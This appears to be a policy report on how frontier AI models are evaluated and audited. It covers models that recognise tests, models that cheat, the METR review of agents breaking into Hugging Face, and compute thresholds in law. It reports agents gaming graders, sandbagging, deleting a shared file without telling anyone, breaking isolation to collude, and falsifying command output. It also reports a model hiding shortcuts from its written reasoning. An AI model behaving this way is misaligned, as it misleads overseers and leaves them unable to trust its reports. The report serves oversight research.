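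These results clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models but cannot rank those two. Even 12 successes in 12 independent attempts put the 95% lower bound on the true success rate at only 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. The result is also limited evidence about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

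Failure on an easy test is a good reason to think that a model is not dangerous, but success is weak evidence that it is. Once every new model passes, the test is saturated. It still gives a lower bound on the models' capability, but a developer can neither use it to rule out danger nor treat a pass as proof of danger. Open Philanthropy therefore called for tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm.

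Such tests would include the hardest steps of a real attack and tasks that take leading experts days or longer. They are expensive, and models can quickly become good enough to pass them, as Zero Energy shows. Finer measurements, such as time and computing cost, can keep a test useful for longer because they can distinguish models that all have perfect pass rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, for example, took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computation.

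Saturation, when a test stops distinguishing between models, is a bigger problem for tests of ability than for tests of disposition, because each generation of models tends to be more capable. But a disposition test can also saturate if all the models misbehave close to 0% of the time. Testers then have to find out whether the models have improved or have learned to recognise the test.

### Models that recognise a test

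AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concerns the tests it runs on models before their release. In one of these, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a very high rate of evaluation awareness, but it does not show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. A model that suspects a test and acts as it would anyway still gives a valid result. The quantity that matters is a difference:

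effect of awareness = P(misbehaviour in real use) − P(misbehaviour in a recognised test)

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own figures on evaluation awareness in automated audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge then scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

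cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair: a reader of the 43% figure cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's other results.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. peralice ran a scenario that tempted the models to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers one scenario, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line, in which case the 34% would understate its cheating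 in real use.

Evaluation awareness affects disposition tests more than ability tests, because a model that recognises the test may simply behave well until it is over. An ability test gives a false result only if the model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warns that awareness could hide dangerous abilities as well as dangerous tendencies. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by the start of the year that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence of them attempting it unprompted. Several generations of models have appeared since, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

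Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. But more capable models are better at spotting small flaws, so a scenario that is realistic enough for one model may not be for its successor.

The stronger remedy is to add evidence from ordinary work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for going further, with staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Observing real use reduces the problem of artificial tests, but the evidence comes after the model has had a chance to cause harm,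 and rare behaviour may take a long time to appear.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from good results more than the evidence from bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

### Models that cheat

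AI agents sometimes complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or ignoring a limit. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often this happens. The test contains 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

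| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. But the rates are averages, so a model with a low rate can still cheat regularly in a particular scenario. The rates also may not hold for other work. On peralice's separate benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the flawed scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice judged that it misreported its work and took advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

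Cheating does more damage to tests of ability than to tests of disposition, because a success may no longer prove that the model has the ability. The US standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information that would not be available in the real situation. The score then exaggerates what the model can do. In a test of disposition, however, detected cheating is a useful result.

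Cheating is common in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some models recognised the rules and broke them anyway. In one case AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. Its attempts extended to an outside service and set off a security alert, but caused no damage.

The best remedy is to review what the agent did in each run before counting a success. AISI used an automated monitor for this, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and compared it with cases of cheating that people had identified. AISI still treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every successful case its review tool found, which removes false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed.

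*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a more hopeful assessment because none of the agents in its collection took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But a list of known incidents cannot show how many went unnoticed, and it supports relying on monitoring only where someone is doing it.

### How training can destroy evidence

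Reviewers often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading this text. Training can make the chain of thought less informative without improving the model's behavior.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Because such a penalty depends on what the text contains, the model can reduce it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training reinforces both changes.

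Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though the remaining shortcuts had become harder to find.

Google gives this accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy preserves evidence, but it depends on engineering careful enough to prevent such accidents. An outside evaluator who sees only the finished model may see no sign that anything went wrong. Regulators who rely on written reasoning therefore need developers to disclose whether training put pressure on it, even by mistake.

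Even a model trained without such pressure may leave less written reasoning to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow AI agents to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

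The loss of written reasoning matters most for tests of disposition. A correct answer can show that a model is able to solve a problem even if it wrote down no reasoning, but an evaluator may need the reasoning to tell a deliberate shortcut from a mistake.

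## How outside evaluators gain access and report what they find

Outside evaluators can correct for weak elicitation, or look for cheating and sandbagging, only if the developer gives them more access than the public has. Officials who use the results also need to know what the evaluators saw, who paid them and what the developer could remove from the report.

### What each level of access can support

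An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. One dangerous answer is enough to show that a product gives dangerous help. Black-box testing can also support a limited claim about safeguards, such as "our testers could not get past the filters in three weeks". But it provides poor evidence about the underlying model, because the evaluator often cannot tell a refusal from an inability, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

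A developer can switch off the filters for evaluators, supply a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, and show them the model's chain of thought. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that worst-case estimates depend on testing versions like these. Such tests can support claims about what the model can do, within the limits of how well evaluators draw out its abilities, and the chain of thought may show that the model recognised the test. The tests cannot show how the model was trained or whether the developer has a more capable one in-house.

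White-box access also gives evaluators the model's weights and internal activity. They can then train the model further, as someone who stole the weights could, and examine its internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance. Company records and staff interviews provide evidence for claims about the developer itself. Records of compute use can reveal an undisclosed training run, while release checklists and interviews can show whether managers followed their own policy.

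An evaluator may get a great deal of one kind of access and none of another, as happened in the best-documented outside investigation of 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access and their findings.

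OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had collaborated or tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set. By the end they had spent six days on site, spoken to nine OpenAI researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The extra data let them correct at least one basic mistake. They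 had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

To check for gaps in its transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This method is good at finding accidental omissions but weaker against deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

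The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program through one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked in order to fool it. The agents had also tampered with the evidence by falsifying the recorded output of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

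The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would want answered, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test how it would have acted in other circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

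The transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that not wanting to deter companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some judgement calls during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

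In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. The criticism of these terms is fair, but it barely weakens the main account of what the agents did, which rests on a large body of records and is unflattering to OpenAI. An official could rely on the report for the events of that week, but not as evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the investigation, but METR neither saw that document before publication nor checked its claims.

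### What officials need from a report

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays and who decides whether the work continues. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditors and developers. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the more demanding audits.

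Outside funding does not remove every conflict of interest. AVERI, the non-profit institute whose staff led the paper, had raised $7.5 million around the time of its launch, according to The Decoder. Some of that money came from employees of leading AI companies, which AVERI hopes to see audited, though these donors may well want more accountability.

Evaluators also need enough time before release. A result that arrives afterwards can still lead to a restriction or a recall, but it cannot inform the decision to release. Results from tests run too early may no longer apply at release, because the developer may since have changed the model, its filters or the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as company governance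 once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after a major training run, release or incident, and monitoring the running service automatically.

They also propose a standard structure for audit reports, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full text, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. No such standard was settled when the paper appeared in January 2026, but METR's report still met much of the need by stating its scope, data, redaction terms and weaknesses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a related proposal. Companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious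 ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Officials who receive a test result still have to work out whether it makes a particular decision safe. A safety case supplies that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Suppose a developer claims that offering a model online will not significantly help novices build a known weapon. It might argue that filters block the dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch anyone who got past them, and that thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence and assumptions. A reviewer who defeats the filters can then see how much of the argument still holds, which is hard to do with separate test scores.

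A safety case also has to cover use inside the company. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release, so a safety case limited to public products would not have covered it. A developer that writes its own safety case can leave out inconvenient evidence, so the safety case's value to officials depends on how much of it an outsider has checked.

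### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor has checked.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off and reasoning visible; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
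| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring equipment or chips |
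| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that the system's designers did not know about |

The lowest and highest levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one in use, but still assumes that nobody is deceiving the auditor. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a well-funded company is looking for every opportunity to cheat. Inspectors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and specialists would attack the verification equipment itself. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and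 China.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor who examines only the flagship product may correctly find it safe but miss a riskier internal model, a mistake the paper calls "portfolio blindness". Similarly, the public service may be well protected while the computers that store the weights are not.

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They called their cost estimates highly uncertain, and the Hugging Face case suggests that some may be too low. METR used about $400,000 worth of computation in six days, which is within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

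### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to refuse some requests for access. Every outsider with access to the systems that hold the weights gives an attacker another possible way in. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, and privacy and export-control laws restrict who may see certain data.

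Arranging access can also delay a release. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that existing arrangements typically involve lengthy legal agreements, a secure physical site or significant limits on the questions researchers may ask. A company in close competition may be unwilling to wait for each new evaluator to complete that process.

Evaluators reply that other industries handle similar secrets. Companies negotiating a merger share confidential information with "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors can work in the developer's offices or on monitored devices, with each person seeing only part of the material and facing penalties for leaks. Agreeing on terms and preparing a secure environment in advance can avoid much of the delay. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing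 a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, some from leading AI companies, on how to arrange secure access.

The security argument for refusing access is strongest when evaluators want to take model weights outside the company, and much weaker when a vetted tester wants the filters switched off or auditors want to read records in a company office. Officials cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a company is protecting a secret or hiding a problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide.

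### Testing hidden weights with hidden questions

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, which will raise the score even if the model has not improved in general. Some questions also contain hazardous or classified information. If the developer runs the test, it normally sees the questions, but an evaluator can run the test independently only by obtaining the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem.

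Confidential computing offers a solution. Both sides send their secrets to an enclave, an encrypted and isolated part of a computer that neither can look into, and the hardware signs an attestation of what the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
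2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. Its attestation shows that the key comes from that software running on genuine hardware.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and computes a fingerprint of each item. It runs the test in a separate compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
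5. The enclave releases one overall score, with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log.

A developer can later use the fingerprint to show customers that they are using the model that earned the score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclaves ran on ordinary processors with limited memory, so they had to compress the model. They compared this setup with the same compressed model on similar processors without an enclave, and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

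| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU even without an enclave, and the enclave multiplied that cost by 2.2. At 1.84 tokens a second, one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's practice cyberattacks would take more than a year and a half. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

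The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem for safety testing, because a compressed copy might fail a dangerous task that the full model could complete. The procedure can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two have the same abilities.

More recent work uses better hardware. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes an early trial with Anthropic and AISI. The trial ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, with biology questions hosted by AISI and an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with one of its Gemini models, in which Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The standards group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied unpublished prompts. OpenMined's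 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls the pilot the first of its kind.

Three months earlier, *AViD Workshop 2026* had called existing confidential computing typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Google's pilot is evidence that the method can work on a leading company's own model, but it does not show that routine testing of the largest models is practical. Google also operates the cloud service that protected the secrets, so evaluators still had to place some trust in the company's technology.

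Enclaves may eventually support more than question-and-answer tests. Tinfoil (2026), which supplies confidential-computing software, reports that the think tank Pour Demain used an enclave to give evaluators limited white-box access, which let them record and alter a model's internal activity without obtaining its weights. The measured overhead was 33–38%, far below the 2025 prototype's, although Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the result.

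### Proving a score without trusting a chip

An earlier proposal does not require trusting a hardware maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with hidden weights achieved its published score. The developer first converts the model's calculations into a long list of mathematical constraints. It then runs the test as usual and generates a proof that each answer came from weights matching a published fingerprint. It bundles these proofs with the results so that anyone can check them.

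The proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. The largest language model in the experiment had only 250,000 parameters, about one 32,000th as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Each proof for this model took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and required a 219-gigabyte key, but took under three seconds to check. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of proving, although several computers could share the work.

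South and colleagues suggested giving answers immediately and proving them later, or proving only those that someone challenges. Faster methods have since appeared, but Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, still judged proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. For now, enclaves are more practical for testing leading models.

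With either method, the evidence shows how the test was run but not whether it was a good test. A model can still underperform on purpose, and running a test inside an enclave doesn't fix weak elicitation. Releasing only an overall score also creates a new problem, because reviewers need the records of individual runs to tell whether a model cheated. An auditor could put an AI reviewer inside the enclave and release only its totals. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists confidential analysis by AI as a topic for future research. The auditor would then depend on a reviewer whose work nobody outside could check against the transcripts. In the Hugging Face investigation, people took some time to notice several of their AI reviewers' mistakes, even though they could read the transcripts.

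## Measuring training compute and setting thresholds

Regulators can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and only if its developer cooperates. Training compute is easier to work with because a developer can estimate it before training starts and report it as a single number. Several laws therefore use training compute to identify which models and companies deserve closer attention.

### Two ways of counting

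One method starts from the model. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation again. That makes roughly six operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* is the number of training tokens.

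The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

*N* is the number of chips, *H* is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, *U* is utilisation (the average share of peak speed the chips achieve) and *L* is the running time in seconds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a convenient example. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

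6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 of them would need about 69 days:

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (16,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 6.0 × 10⁶ seconds

An inspector can check one method against the other because they draw on different records. Suppose a developer declared this model, but electricity records showed the cluster busy for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, leaving 1.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained, enough to train another very large model. But the records would also fit the declaration if breakdowns had reduced average utilisation to 28%. The inspector would therefore have a reason to ask for the activity logs, but no proof that anyone trained a second model.

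An example in the European Commission's annex shows why both are worth using. The annex estimates the compute for a one-billion-parameter language model from 370,000 hours of H100 use, assuming 50% utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the first formula, a dense model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation or did other work during those hours.

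Both formulas are easy to misapply. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so putting the total number of weights into the first formula overstates the compute. The second formula's result depends on the numerical precision used in training. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an outsider who doesn't know which the developer used could be wrong by a factor of two.

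### The legal thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal or voluntary duties begin. The table lists the main thresholds and how long the cluster in the Llama example would take to reach each.

| Training compute | Where it applies | What it triggers | Time on 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | An indication that a model is "general-purpose", if it can generate language, or images or video from text | 4.4 hours |
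| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | A presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | 18 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Classification as a "frontier model", with duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | 6 months |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins and to monitor it afterwards.

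A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places heavier duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the 2023 US executive order had both a 10²⁶ threshold and a separate reporting rule for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A rule based on capacity can apply before anyone has trained a model.

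### What the EU counts

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which leaves room for argument about what belongs in the total. As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its more detailed guidance follows.

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Safety tests and other purely diagnostic work |
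| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs taught this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments and research that taught only the staff something |

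All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, for a model that used 1.17 × 10²⁵. This margin is tolerable when the figure is used only to decide who gets a closer look. It would be a bigger problem in a treaty that made exceeding the threshold a violation.

### How many models are above the line

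Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 25 models for which it gave a figure were above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

These counts are approximate because many developers disclose too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI estimated some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. On models whose training compute was known, this method's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

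In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It puts the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest current training run would be one fifth of the largest run's compute after one year and 1/125 after three years.

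### Why a threshold is only a filter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to anyone above a set value of some quantity. The quantity need not measure harm directly. For example, a tax office may audit large companies more often without believing that they all cheat.

Some models trained with a great deal of compute, such as one that only plays chess, pose little danger of the kind these laws address. A small model specialised in biology might be much more dangerous. Even among general-purpose models, ranking by compute is unreliable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5.

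Such mistakes are tolerable in a filter if someone checks its results, but a ban gives less opportunity to correct them. Several treaty proposals would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four that specify a limit on total training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The lowest thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and because they consider a limit that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded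 the limit for prohibited runs.

### Four ways compute can mislead

Algorithmic progress makes the models just below a fixed compute threshold more capable over time. If better methods and data halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will produce a model that once took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting operations.

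*Reinforcement learning and synthetic data.* Brundage and colleagues note that early rules focused on pre-training, but reinforcement learning, in which a model typically produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, has since become relatively more important. Generating a token takes about 2*P* operations, and training on it takes about 6*P*. If the model writes 100 samples of *L* tokens each and trains on the best ten, generation takes about 200*PL* operations and training takes about 60*PL*. Applying the 6*PD* formula to the ten samples alone would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

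The EU's rule on discarded samples covers this case, so the problem is mostly record-keeping. Further training by other companies is harder to cover. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

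*Computation at inference.* A model can often get better results by reasoning for longer or making several attempts, and this extra computation doesn't count as training. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its practice cyberattacks, and scores were still rising at that limit. An attempt of that length would take a model the size of Llama 3.1 about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/470,000 of the computation used to train it. A model that is harmless with little computation at inference can therefore be dangerous with more, even though the training compute on which the law relies is unchanged.

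*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ FLOP in one that compensates with more compute at inference. The reduction will be largest for tasks where the user can quickly tell which attempt worked.

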